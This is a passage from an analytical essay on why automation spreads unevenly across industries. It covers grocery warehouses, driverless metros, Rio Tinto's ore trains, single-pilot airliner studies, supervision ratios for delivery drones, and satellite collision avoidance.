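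Distance is another possible cause. A few large warehouses are usually further from customers than hundreds of stores, which makes delivery slower and more expensive. A warehouse that cost $40 million a year and saved $8 of labour per order would break even at five million orders a year. If longer delivery trips added $3 to the cost of each order, it would need eight million. With six million orders it would then lose money, and either the shortage of orders or the length of the trips could explain the loss.

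Filling online orders from stores instead of warehouses had also become more attractive. Kroger already paid for its stores and their stock, so filling orders there mainly required extra labour. It was also expanding its work with delivery companies such as Instacart, DoorDash and Uber Eats, which could reach customers from those stores. An online grocer without stores would not have this option, even with the same robots and number of orders.

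The technology may have worked but been too expensive. Grocery Dive reports that Kroger said in mid-2024 it would install new Ocado equipment to make the warehouses more efficient, which suggests there was room for improvement. Better or cheaper robots might have covered their cost with the same number of orders, so the closures could reflect technical difficulty as well as scale.

Finally, Kroger may have become less patient. Less than a year before the closures, it was planning to expand the network. Then its interim chief executive, Ron Sargent, promised to address its online losses, and the company reviewed every site. Kroger expected its online operating profit to improve by about $400 million in 2026. Different managers might have given the newer warehouses longer to attract customers.

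The number of orders at each warehouse would help separate these explanations. If the three that closed handled far fewer orders than the five that stayed open, scale would be the most likely reason. If they handled about as many, delivery distances and the cost of using nearby stores would be more likely.

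## Trains: forty years of driverless metros and few conversions

UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) counts 2,279 km of fully automated metro line in 60 urban areas at the end of 2023, only 11% of the world's metro length. The share is this small even though the first driverless metro opened in 1981, 27 years before the first commercial driverless haul trucks. Metro trains also ought to be easy to automate, because they run on rails, mostly in tunnels or on viaducts that keep the public out, and stop at the same stations all day.

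In several cities, we can also read why the metro's owner removed its drivers or kept them, which we can't do for mines and warehouses. These records exist because most metros belong to public authorities, which have to justify large investments in writing.

### What is left for the driver to do

The table shows who does what at each grade of automation. It follows WMATA's *Rail Modernization Program Plan* (2025), from Washington's transit authority.

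| Grade | Starts and stops the train | Closes the doors | Handles disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | System | Attendant | Attendant |
| GoA4 | System | System | System |

GoA2 dates from the 1960s, when London's Victoria line became one of the first to use it. Computers have been driving metro trains for more than half a century. The person in the cab stayed to work the doors, watch the track and deal with trouble, and a GoA4 line has to cover those jobs in some other way.

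A driverless metro first needs a train control system. In modern systems, trains report their position by radio, and computers keep them a safe distance apart. The metro also needs a way to stop people from falling or climbing onto the track, usually platform doors that open only when a train is standing behind them. When Copenhagen's driverless metro opened in 2002, its above-ground stations had no doors and relied on sensors to detect anyone on the track. False alarms kept stopping the trains, so in 2014 and 2015 the metro fitted doors at those stations, which proved more reliable than the sensors.

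The remaining jobs are less visible. China's Ministry of Transport requires new driverless lines to pass tests of, among other things, remote control, obstacle detection, passenger alarms, and protection against someone getting caught between the train and the platform doors. When a train stops between stations and the control centre can't restart it, someone has to get to it, or the passengers have to be able to walk out. This is easy in some tunnels, but in others it is the most expensive part of the project.

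### New lines automate, and most old ones don't

In 2018 there were 64 fully automated lines totalling 1,026 km. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) projected that this length would triple by 2023, but it slightly more than doubled. Counts depend on what qualifies as a metro. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* cites a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger that found only 1,686 km in 2023.

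Riyadh alone has since added a 176 km driverless network, according to Hilotin's *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros (as of 2025)*. Mainland China had 1,925 km of GoA4 line in June 2026, according to its urban rail association, CAMET, in *2026 年上半年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026).

Network size alone does not determine which cities lead in metro automation. Of the cities with the world's ten longest metro networks, only Shanghai, Beijing, Seoul and Shenzhen were also in the top ten for automated length in 2023. Chengdu, Guangzhou, Tokyo, London (443 km), Moscow and New York were missing, while the French city of Lille made the list with a 45 km metro. Shanghai ranked first for both total and automated length, but only 174 of its 802 km were automated.

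A large network can share software, training and a control centre between its lines, but each platform needs its own doors. A city with ten times as many stations has ten times as many platforms to rebuild, and more trains to replace. The cost per train therefore falls much less with size than the cost per truck does at a mine, where one set of radio masts can serve the whole fleet.

The age of the line is a much better guide. In the first half of 2026, Chinese cities opened 118 km of new metro line, and 90 km of it, or 76%, was GoA4. Among all Chinese metro lines in service at the end of June, the share was at most 19%. Very little of the growth came from conversions. GoA4 line length rose by 97 km over those six months, from the 1,828 km in CAMET's *2025 年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026), and new openings account for all but about 7 km of the increase. The pattern extends beyond China. *No Need to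 Wait*, by the Effective Transit Alliance, a New York group that campaigns for automation, puts the automated share of new rapid transit lines with no street crossings at 73% in 2025.

The same cities, with the same labour costs and access to the same suppliers, therefore automate their new lines and leave drivers on their old ones. The cost of retrofitting explains this well, unlike the scale of the city or the difficulty of driving a train. WMATA estimates that converting an existing line costs $40 million to $50 million a mile, while building a new one costs $800 million to $1 billion. If automating a new line cost about as much per mile as converting an old one, it would add around 5% to the cost of construction, and nobody would have to tear out working signals or close a busy station.

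### London's appraisal

Transport for London estimated, in an internal business case leaked in 2020, that converting the Underground to driverless trains would cost over £7 billion. Savings and extra revenue would recover only about a fifth of that, leaving a net cost of £5.6 billion. According to Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'*, none of the lines would have covered its costs over the life of the equipment. Transport for London did find "reasonable value for money" where driverless operation was part of a wider upgrade of the line and its trains.

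The savings were small because the trains would still have carried staff. According to Hawkins in *Driverless Trains on London Underground*, London's deep lines run in narrow single-track tunnels with no walkway beside the train, and some stations are far apart. Platforms vary in height and many are curved, leaving wide gaps. The appraisal therefore assumed an attendant on board, less qualified than a driver, to help passengers and handle problems, which cancelled most of the saving from removing the driver. Verdict reports that staff costs would have fallen by only 10% to 20%, and that higher maintenance costs would have offset that saving.

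This makes the margin in the break-even formula close to zero, because every extra train would also need an attendant. The appraisal even included an expected loss where other operators expect a gain, because trains would have stood longer at each station while mechanical gap fillers extended and retracted.

The whole case depends on whether the attendants were necessary, which is open to question. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987, but it keeps a member of staff on every train. Its platforms are straight and level, and it has historic rights to operate in a way that a newly converted line might not be allowed to. Supporters of driverless trains have called the estimates exaggerated. Without attendants, the staff savings would be several times larger, but passengers would need another way out of the tunnels.

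The differences between lines are more informative than the total, because they show that having many passengers per platform helps the case for conversion, while having a big fleet spread over many quiet stations hurts it. The Waterloo & City line, which has five trains and four platforms, was one of the stronger cases, though it still lost money. The Victoria line did better than the Piccadilly because it has a small fleet and few platforms, all of them busy. The shallow lines, such as the District and Metropolitan, did worst. On some of their branches, two kinds of train share a platform, so platform doors can't line up with both.

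Metros could also get most of the benefit without removing drivers. Platform doors prevent deaths whether or not there is a driver, and automatic driving with a driver in the cab (GoA2) already lets trains run closer together. WMATA independently estimated that new signals alone would bring 72% of the benefits of full modernisation. An owner who has already installed them has less to gain from going driverless.

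In 2012 London Underground's director of strategy said it was "very unlikely" ever to buy trains with conventional drivers' cabs again, according to BBC News' *TfL denies driverless Tube rain trial on London Underground* (2012). The British government later made its pandemic bailouts conditional on further study of driverless trains, and the 2021 agreement required a full business case for the Piccadilly and Waterloo & City lines (minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *London Underground*, 2021). The mayor, Sadiq Khan, ended the work in November 2024. He said conversion would cost billions of pounds on each line and would make sense only alongside new trains, signals and platform doors, according to The Independent's *TfL axes plans for driverless trains across London Underground*.

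The Piccadilly line is getting 94 new trains anyway. They have cabs, but Talora's *Driverless tube trains ruled out by City Hall* notes that the manufacturer designed them so that London could convert them to driverless operation later. Unless London installs new signals and platform doors at the same time as the trains, that option will probably go unused for years.

### What was different in Paris

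Paris opened Line 14, a high-capacity metro line built to be driverless, in 1998. Its success led the operator, RATP, to consider converting an old line. A 2003 study found that conversion was technically possible and financially worthwhile, and Rail Engineer's *Paris Metro Line 1* explains that severe overcrowding made Line 1 the obvious candidate. RATP's board approved the project in 2004. Heavy work began in 2007, and from November 2011 trains with and without drivers shared the track, according to Île-de-France Mobilités' *L'opération d'automatisation de la ligne 1* (2012). RATP finished the conversion in 2012 without any long closure.

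Unlike London's, the business case for automating Paris Metro Line 1 looks favourable. ALAMYS's 2012 presentation *Paris Metro Line 1 Automation Program* forecast a 30% fall in operating costs per carriage-kilometre and a rise of about 10% in peak capacity. With no drivers to roster, RATP could also change the timetable for an unexpected event at an hour's notice instead of three months'. RATP expected to earn back the added investment in under ten years, though Hawkins gives a payback period of 15 years.

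Line 1 runs through shallow tunnels that hold both tracks, with stations close together and platforms that are mostly straight and similar in height. Passengers can get out of a stopped train fairly easily, so RATP didn't need to put an attendant on each one. London's deputy mayor for transport said that matching this on the city's deep lines would take "an entire tunnel widening project". This technical difficulty comes from tunnels dug long before anyone considered driverless trains, not from the task of driving.

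Labour relations also differed. RATP negotiated with its unions in advance and moved Line 1's drivers to other lines or into supervisory jobs, while London's unions opposed conversion from the start. An agreement like RATP's makes a conversion easier, but it wouldn't have reduced the cost of London's tunnels.

Andy Byford, then London's transport commissioner, said his staff had asked their French counterparts about conversion. According to him, the French said they could not have justified the kind of retrofit London was being asked to consider (ActonW3, *Driverless Tube Trains Ruled Out by TfL Commissioner*). Byford thought the plan was a folly, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the comment fits what Paris has done since. RATP has converted one more line, Line 4. Line 13 is next, with new trains due from 2027 and the first driverless ones at the end of 2032, according to Siemens Mobility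 (2025), which is supplying the system. In April 2026, five of the 16 lines in Paris, the city with the best-known conversion, were GoA4 and the other 11 still had drivers (RATP Group, *Métro automatique*, 2026).

### Waiting for the old trains to wear out

A metro carriage lasts about 40 years, and signals last decades too. If an authority waits until both need replacing, the extra cost of going driverless is only the difference in price between driverless and new conventional equipment. UITP estimates that a well-timed conversion can pay for itself within a decade (*UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*, International Railway Journal).

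Other cities seem to have drawn the same lesson. Madrid is timing the conversion of its busiest line, Line 6, to coincide with new trains and planned track renewal, and expects to reach GoA4 by July 2027. Copenhagen is converting a suburban railway. It has ordered 226 driverless trains for around €3 billion, with the first due in service in 2032 (Metro Rail Today), and a separate €270 million contract will equip the 170 km network for unattended running (Railway Gazette's *Infrastructure news*). The trains cost about 11 times as much as that contract, so replacing them early would have made the conversion uneconomic.

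Washington is at an earlier stage, and its figures show that drivers' wages may matter little. In WMATA's December 2025 plan, converting the Red Line, with platform doors at all 27 stations, would cost about $1.8 billion. Full automation would cut running costs by up to $13 million a year, so those savings alone would take a century or more to cover the investment. The case for conversion rests instead on benefits to the region of up to $93 million a year, mainly passengers' time and lives saved. With these included, WMATA expects the new signals to pay for themselves in eight years, and the platform doors and full automation to add only three years to that. A mining company deciding whether to keep its drivers has no equivalent to the passenger time that a public authority can count as a benefit.

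The platform doors are also holding up the schedule. WMATA's *Rail Modernization Update* (2026) explains that signals and trains should pass federal review without much trouble, but the doors must go through historic preservation and design reviews because the stations are architectural landmarks. Operators would stay in the cab until at least 2033, according to ABC News' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026).

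Washington's metro trains drove themselves at GoA2 from the system's opening in 1976. In 2009, a fault in the signalling system that keeps trains apart led to a collision that killed nine people, and WMATA switched every line to manual driving. It began restoring automatic driving only in December 2024, although its chief executive has said that the automatic driving system was not the part that failed.

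### Lille's short trains

WMATA estimates that full automation would cut the cost of adding a train to the timetable by up to 41%. With savings that large, it makes sense to run more, smaller trains.

Lille designed its metro around this idea. The first line opened in 1983 with trains only 26 metres long and about two metres wide. Each carried around 150 people, and at busy times they came about once a minute. To carry 10,000 passengers an hour in one direction, a line needs 17 trains an hour if each holds 600 people, or 67 if each holds 150. If a round trip takes an hour, the line with larger trains needs 17 drivers at work at any moment and the line with smaller trains needs 67, so automating the line with smaller trains saves about four times as many driver posts.

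Few cities of Lille's size could have afforded such a service with drivers. The short trains also made the stations cheaper, since a platform only has to be as long as the train. Montreal's driverless network, which opened its first phase in 2023, uses the same approach. Its stations are 250 feet long, half the length of those on the city's older metro, because running trains frequently makes up for their shorter length.

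Lille fits neither explanation well. It had many trains for a small city because they needed no drivers, so counting them after automation would mistake an effect of automation for its cause, as it would with the smaller driverless haul trucks. Before automation, Lille had an empty site where the tunnels, platforms and trains could be designed to fit one another.

### Rio Tinto's ore trains

Freight has one large example, Rio Tinto's AutoHaul system, which runs iron ore trains without drivers on about 1,700 km of the company's own track in the Pilbara. The fleet has around 200 locomotives, usually three to a train, or roughly 60 trains. Each train is about 2.4 km long and carries about 28,000 tonnes. A round trip averages 800 km and takes about 40 hours, including loading and unloading.

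Rio Tinto's driverless train project was late and went far over budget. The company approved $518 million in 2012 and planned to finish in 2015. The first driverless delivery came in July 2018, the system covered the network by the end of that year, and the cost reached $940 million. The project ran into these problems even though the railway was private, the region was nearly empty, and its owner had already automated its trucks.

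Savings on wages alone would hardly have justified that investment. Sixty trains with five drivers each would need 300 drivers, who would cost $60 million a year at $200,000 each, including flights and housing. At that rate, the investment would take almost 16 years to pay off, before interest and upkeep. But trains with drivers also had to stop for crew changes, which added about an hour to each trip. Cutting an hour from a 40-hour trip lets the same trains carry about 2.5% more. On a railway that moves around 330 million tonnes a year, that is about 8 million more tonnes, worth $240 million at a margin of $30 a tonne.

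This gain is real only if the railway limits production, which it apparently did at the time. In 2016 Rio Tinto cut its production forecast for the following year by at least 10 million tonnes and blamed the delay to AutoHaul. The gain from longer running, g, probably mattered most in its break-even calculation, rather than the driver's pay.

On most freight railways both terms are small. An ore train with one driver carries as much in a trip as a hundred large haul trucks, so on the figures above the drivers' pay comes to about 18 cents a tonne. Ordinary freight trains carry less than Rio Tinto's, but the wage is still spread over thousands of tonnes, and a railway with spare track gains little from saving an hour. A count of units is most misleading here, because even an enormous freight company may have few drivers to remove for each kilometre of track it would have to equip.

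Automating a typical freight railway would also cost more than automating Rio Tinto's. A typical freight train crosses public roads, shares track with passenger trains and may run over lines that belong to several companies, each with its own signals. Any one of those lines could make a driver necessary. If a coupling breaks, a crew can walk back and deal with it, whereas a driverless train blocks the line until somebody arrives. Rio Tinto owns the mines, the track, the trains and the ports, so it could make every change itself and keep all of the benefit.

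It is harder to explain why BHP and Fortescue kept their drivers for years after AutoHaul had shown that the technology worked. Both run private ore railways similar to Rio Tinto's in the same region, with similar wages and very long trains. Their railways may not have been short of capacity, or the $940 million cost may have put them off.

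## Aircraft: pilots in airliners and shared supervisors for drones

Metro operators have to buy new signals and usually platform doors before they can remove drivers. Airliners already have much of the equipment to fly themselves but still carry two pilots. Regulators have examined why in detail, so aviation shows more clearly than most industries whether the obstacle to autonomy is doing the task or proving that nobody needs to be present.

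### From five people in the cockpit to two

A long-distance airliner of the 1940s could have two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better voice radio had replaced most radio operators by the end of the 1950s. Navigators stayed on ocean routes until the 1960s and 1970s, when equipment that tracked the aircraft's own movements replaced them. Flight engineers, who looked after the engines, fuel and electrics, were the last of the three to go. In 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the coming generation of jets, although the main pilots' union had pressed for a third crew member. The Boeing 747-400, which entered service in 1989, needed two people in the cockpit, one fewer than earlier 747s.

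On a modern jet, the autopilot can take over shortly after take-off and fly the planned route. To land, it follows two radio beams from the runway, one for direction and one for the angle of descent. Near the ground, a radio altimeter triggers the system to raise the nose, reduce power and keep the aircraft on the centreline. The pilots lower the wheels and flaps, talk to controllers, and decide whether to abandon the landing. In fog, controllers keep other traffic away from the beams, much as a mine keeps the public off its haul roads.

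Navigators and flight engineers each had a separate job that equipment could do, but much of the second pilot's job is to check the first pilot and take over if the first pilot can't continue.

### One pilot awake and one asleep

An EASA project that reported in June 2025 studied what would happen without that check. It considered two proposals: having one pilot fly the cruise while the other rests, and having only one pilot for the whole flight. Either would have to be as safe as today's two-pilot flights.

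*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examines the first proposal, under which one pilot would be alone for up to 150 minutes. The abbreviations in the title are the industry's terms for the two proposals. European rules already allow a pilot to nap, but for no more than 45 minutes.

The researchers went through about 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a fire, and asked what would change with one pilot. They drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of European pilots and two sets of simulator experiments. The experiments in an Airbus A320 simulator examined tiredness and waking up, while those in an A350 simulator examined how pilots coped with failures.

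Pilot incapacitation was the main worry. A pilot who collapses or becomes confused normally has a colleague in the next seat, and in an older simulator study colleagues noticed even subtle signs after an average of 90 seconds. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every kind of impairment. Software could detect strange commands, but a pilot in cruise may not need to enter any for a long time. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they might miss mild confusion, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

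The lone pilot may also get sleepy. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

Waking the other pilot doesn't immediately restore a full crew. Grogginess after sleep (sleep inertia) can last up to 35 minutes. The simulator experiment didn't find that grogginess made crews perform worse, but few people took part, and the pilot who had been resting was already awake and in the cockpit when the simulated engine caught fire. In the A350 experiment, most pilots struggled to follow a rule that kept the newly woken pilot away from decisions for a fixed time. A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves no time for such a rule, because at 35,000 feet people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.

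The experiments also gave an example of why a second pilot is useful. One pilot, alone during a passenger's medical emergency, chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back. A lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for 150 minutes, longer than the average of a little over two hours that healthy pilots go between toilet breaks.

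EASA found that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, partly because it lacked evidence. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the new systems they planned, and Rutten and colleagues repeatedly point out that nobody could estimate how well those systems would work.

Most of the hazards come from relying on one pilot who may be asleep, ill or mistaken, and few concern the autopilot's ability to fly. The hazards of relying on one pilot are problems of partial automation. An aircraft with no pilot would avoid them, but its software would have to make the decisions that the second pilot now checks.

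*EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, a trade press article by Gilbert, presented the result as a pause. EASA wants manufacturers to put better monitoring and workload-reducing systems into cockpits with two pilots first, then use experience from those flights to judge whether fewer pilots would be safe. This would provide evidence without putting passengers at risk, but airlines would pay for the new equipment before they could save any wages.

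### Why one pilot is nearly as hard as none

For the second proposal, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) reviewed ways to replace the second pilot altogether. A trained cabin crew member could act as a backup, but would need regular practice and would have to be on every flight. A pilot on the ground could assist one aircraft continuously, but this would not save any wages. A ground pilot who covered several flights, as a supervisor does, would save wages but would depend on a secure and reliable radio link. Automation could also take over the second pilot's work.

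Aviation doctors' "1% rule" shows how much the second pilot contributes. Under the rule, pilots may fly if their risk of sudden incapacitation is no more than 1% a year, or roughly one in a million per hour. Only about a tenth of a flight is so close to the ground that a pilot's collapse is immediately dangerous, and the rule is based on the assumption that the other pilot will then save the aircraft in 99 cases out of 100. Multiplying one in a million by a tenth and by a hundredth gives one crash in a billion hours.

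If the only pilot collapses at any stage of the flight, the aircraft will crash unless it can land itself. To get back to one crash in a billion hours, the automatic system would have to succeed 999 times in 1,000. Medical incapacitation is rarer than the rule allows. An American study that Rutten and colleagues cite found about one case in 22 million flight hours. At that rate, a system that worked 98% of the time would be enough.

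Partial impairment is much more common and much harder for a machine to recognise. Pilots in the EASA survey noticed a colleague with subtle incapacitation about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. That figure probably includes extreme tiredness, and pilots with something to report may have been more likely to respond. Even if the true rate were a hundred times lower, it would still be far above the rate of medical collapse.

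American accident records from the 1980s suggest that having a second pilot saves lives when one is incapacitated. They include 32 cases of incapacitation on charter and similar flights, with 32 deaths, all on aircraft with one pilot. In 51 cases on scheduled airlines, the other pilot landed safely. The comparison may overstate the risk of flying with one pilot, because accident records could miss pilots who fell ill alone and still landed.

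Rutten and colleagues conclude that an airliner with one pilot would have to be able to fly almost fully autonomously. The pilot would mostly monitor the flight, then have to make difficult decisions at short notice. The aircraft would need automatic taxiing and take-off, which are still being researched. An airline would therefore pay for most of the technology of a pilotless aircraft but save only half of the pilots' wages.

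Several small jets, including some Cessna Citations and the HondaJet, are already approved to fly with one pilot. Regulators treat airliners differently partly because airliners carry 10 to 100 times as many passengers, so each crash kills more people. The rules also allow more frequent equipment failures in small aircraft.

### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators require that each type of failure that would destroy a large airliner occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this figure on old accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one every ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 potentially catastrophic types of failure, so they allowed each type a hundredth of that rate.

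Flight testing can't show that an aircraft meets this target. By the 3/n rule, it would take three billion hours without a failure. All the world's airliners together fly roughly 60 million hours a year, so they would need about 50 years to fly that many.

Engineers instead test the parts and calculate the risk for the whole. If three computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, and they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But the calculation is wrong if one cause can stop all three, such as the same software error in each. No accepted method can measure such a low failure rate for software, so regulators check how its developers specified, wrote and tested it. That works best when the developers can say in advance exactly what the software should do, which is much harder for situations such as smoke from an unknown source with storms over the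 nearest airport.

These calculations also depend on the pilots. Certification rules treat a failure as less severe if the crew can deal with it, and so allow it to happen more often. Without pilots, some of those failures would become catastrophic, and equipment that once met the standard no longer would. Relying on pilots is also risky. Boeing assumed that crews would quickly counter a fault in an automatic control system on the 737 MAX. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, the crews didn't manage to, and the crashes killed 346 people.

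### What an airline would save

To estimate roughly what pilots cost, suppose a 180-seat jet flies 4,000 hours a year and each pilot flies 800. With two pilots on each flight, the aircraft needs ten. At $200,000 each, including benefits, they cost $2 million a year. If the airline spends $8,000 per flight hour in total, including fuel, aircraft, staff and airports, pilots account for about 6% of its costs. At $350,000 each, which is closer to pay at the big American airlines, their share is about 10%. At the lower pay figure, with 150 passengers on board, pilots cost a little over $3 per passenger per hour.

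Pilots are a small share of an airline's costs, but at $2 million per aircraft, airlines would save roughly $60 billion a year by flying the world's nearly 30,000 airliners without them. Most airliners belong to a few families of aircraft, so one design and one approval could cover thousands. A lack of scale is therefore a poor explanation for why airliners still have pilots.

The first step would save much less. In the cruise study, Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit because they assumed that limits on pilots' working hours would not change. Airlines would still have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training. If regulators relaxed the limits, a long flight that now carries three or four pilots might need fewer, and the savings could be much larger.

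One extra crash a year could also cancel the wages saved by a large fleet. On the figures above, 1,000 pilotless airliners would save $2 billion a year. A crash that killed 180 people would cost the same amount, if each life is valued at $10 million and the aircraft and other losses come to $200 million. The fleet would have to carry passengers for three years without an extra crash to show from experience alone that such crashes happen less than once a year.

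### Landing when the pilot can't

Some small aircraft can already fly and land without help from a pilot, but only in an emergency. A passenger can turn the system on by pressing a button, or it can turn itself on when it detects that the pilot isn't responding. It chooses an airport, taking account of fuel, weather and runway length, then announces its plans over the radio, lands and stops. It finds the runway mainly by satellite navigation, so it doesn't need the radio beams that airliners use.

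The first such landing in a real emergency took place in Colorado in December 2025, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure. Its two pilots were conscious but left the system on.

A fairly unreliable system can still be very useful in this role. Suppose it fails once in every 100 landings and the pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours. In 100 million hours, 100 flights would need the system and it would fail on one of them, whereas without it all 100 would probably crash. If the same system made every landing on a fleet whose flights lasted an hour, it would crash once in every 100 hours. Regulators can therefore accept it as a last resort long before they could accept it as a replacement for the pilot. A safe emergency landing is good evidence that the system can do the task, but little evidence that it can do so a million times in a row.

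### Delivery drones

A delivery drone carries a small parcel or a meal for a few miles. If each drone had its own pilot at $50 an hour, and a round trip took 15 minutes, the pilot would add $12.50 to every delivery. Few customers would pay that much to have a meal delivered, so the companies had to plan from the start for each pilot to supervise several drones.

Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, says its individual flights "do not require human interaction". Its software plans the route, checks the drone and responds to problems, while pilots in remote centres supervise many flights across whole service areas. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, still classes them as pilots, although their job is supervisory.

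Regulators decide how many drones each pilot may supervise. Australia's aviation regulator sets the limit at one unless a company gets special approval (CASA, 2024). Australian Aviation reports that Swoop Aero, a drone company in Melbourne, received approval for five and hoped to reach 30. In the United States, FAA's *Wing Christiansburg record of decision* concerns raising the limit in one Virginia town from two drones per pilot to eight. FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) from January allows Zipline, an American company, six drones per pilot, and a second waiver from November, FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), allows ten.

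| Operation | Drones per pilot | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Wing, Christiansburg, Virginia | 2, to rise to 8 | Deliveries to customers |
| Swoop Aero, Australia | 5 | Flights run from a remote centre |
| Zipline, January 2025 | 6 | Parachutes; only brief flight over outsiders |
| Zipline, November 2025 | 10 | Areas closed to outsiders; no paid deliveries |

These ratios can overstate the labour saved. Zipline's permission for ten drones requires, in addition to the pilot, enough observers on the ground to watch the sky for two miles around each drone.

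A small operation may have too few flights to reach its limit on drones per pilot. Wing expected up to about 100 flights a day in Christiansburg. If each flight took 15 minutes and they were spread over a ten-hour day, an average of only 2.5 drones would be in the air at once. A pilot for the town alone would then cost $5 per delivery, whether the limit was eight drones or 30. Keeping eight drones in the air all day would take 320 flights and lower the cost to $1.56 per delivery. Wing can fill more of each pilot's time by running several towns from one centre.

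Drone delivery companies are planning for far more flights. Wing reports well over a million deliveries and an expansion to nearly 20 American metropolitan areas (*Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*). It also plans a Texas factory that could make tens of thousands of drones a year (Comoglio, 2026, *Wing to Invest Up to $125 Million in Fort Worth Drone Factory*). Zipline has asked for permission to make up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson (Walsh, 2026, *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*). Uber is aiming for a million a day by 2029 (Daleo, 2026, *Uber's Drone Delivery Bet*).

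These figures are upper limits and goals, and demand may fall well short of them. But if Zipline made 130,000 quarter-hour trips in a 14-hour day, it would have about 2,300 drones in the air at once. With eight drones per pilot, it would need about 290 pilots on duty at once.

### American rules for flying out of sight

Drone deliveries depend on flying beyond visual line of sight, where the pilot can't see the aircraft. According to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*, a delivery company must currently complete a five-phase air carrier certification and obtain an exemption or waiver for these flights. Each company bears this fixed cost, which is hardest on small ones.

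In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, known as Part 108, to replace the case-by-case system. FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that companies would get either a permit for low-risk work or a more demanding certificate for larger, heavier or faster drones and for bigger fleets. The limits would get stricter as more people live or gather below, and the FAA would still judge plans to fly several drones at once case by case. *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that carrying people would remain forbidden.

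Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA's BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance* reports that the proposal would also let staff operate drones without an FAA pilot's certificate. Each operation would have a supervisor responsible for safety and, where necessary, flight coordinators who monitor flights and can step in. The FAA also proposed to prohibit manual control by a pilot, and DLA Piper (2025) records objections from many companies, so the regulator wanted more automation than parts of the industry did.

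The rule still wasn't final on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The rule had been under White House review since July. One dispute is over a proposed requirement that crewed aircraft yield to drones in some places if they don't broadcast their position. The FAA reopened public comments on this part in January. Congress's auditors have also found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. Work on preventing collisions between drones is further along. Since July 2024 Wing and Zipline have shared airspace around Dallas by exchanging flight plans automatically, under an authorisation that FAA (2024) called a first for American aviation.

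### Scale, low stakes or both

The number of flights can't explain why drones, rather than airliners, were first to stop having one pilot each. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, so they match Wing's first million drone deliveries in about ten days.

Low stakes explain more, because they let a drone company gather adequate evidence of safety from its own deliveries, which an airliner manufacturer can't do. A million flights without a serious failure would suggest a failure rate below three in a million. That might be good enough for a light drone made mostly of foam, since it usually does little damage when it comes down, but airlines with the same rate could have about 100 crashes a year.

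Zipline's two waivers allow ten drones per pilot where outsiders are kept away, but only six where a drone might briefly pass over them. This is weak evidence that higher stakes lead to stricter limits, because the waivers differ in other ways, including the observers. The proposed American rule explicitly sets stricter limits where more people are below. It also holds larger fleets to a higher standard, so in this respect scale makes approval harder.

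But low stakes alone aren't enough. A surveyor who inspects roofs with a small drone normally flies it personally, though it could do little more harm than a delivery drone. The surveyor makes only a few varied flights and has to be at the site anyway, so removing the pilot would save almost nothing. Low stakes made it possible for Wing to get permission to remove the individual pilot, and Wing had a strong reason to seek it because it repeats much the same flight thousands of times, at a price that couldn't cover a pilot's pay.

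Cargo aircraft could help show whether airliners keep their pilots because of the danger to passengers or because large aircraft are difficult to fly. Freight jets carry no passengers, yet they still have two pilots, partly because a crash could kill people on the ground or in another aircraft. If the risk to passengers matters most, freighters should lose their pilots well before passenger jets of the same type. In an early step, the manufacturer Elroy Air demonstrated a hybrid-electric cargo aircraft with no pilot aboard in Louisiana in August 2026, according to AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026). A pilot on the ground still flew it remotely.

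## Spacecraft: single probes and large constellations

Satellites have never had pilots on board. Operators on the ground plan what each satellite will do and send it commands. Fleets range from one satellite to more than 10,000, but all satellites with thrusters in low Earth orbit share the task of avoiding debris and other satellites.

### How analysts avoid a collision

The European Space Agency (ESA) protects about 20 satellites in low orbit. The work starts when the US Space Force, which tracks objects in orbit, sends an alert that two of them are due to pass close together. The alert gives the time of closest approach, the expected distance and the uncertainty in both positions. A typical satellite in low orbit gets hundreds of these alerts a week, according to ESA's *Automating collision avoidance* (2019).

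ESA's software then refines the estimate by combining the American figures for the other object with ESA's own calculation of where its satellite will be. It repeats this as new tracking data arrive. For most alerts, the estimated risk falls over the week.

The next step is to calculate the probability of a collision. Schaus, Weber and colleagues, in *ESA’s Collision Avoidance System at ESOC*, list several methods, most of which treat the encounter as a flat target. Uncertainty spreads the possible miss distances over a bell-shaped cloud, and the probability is the share of the cloud that falls inside a circle the size of the two objects combined. If the circle is small and the uncertainty is the same in every direction, this is roughly

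P = (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

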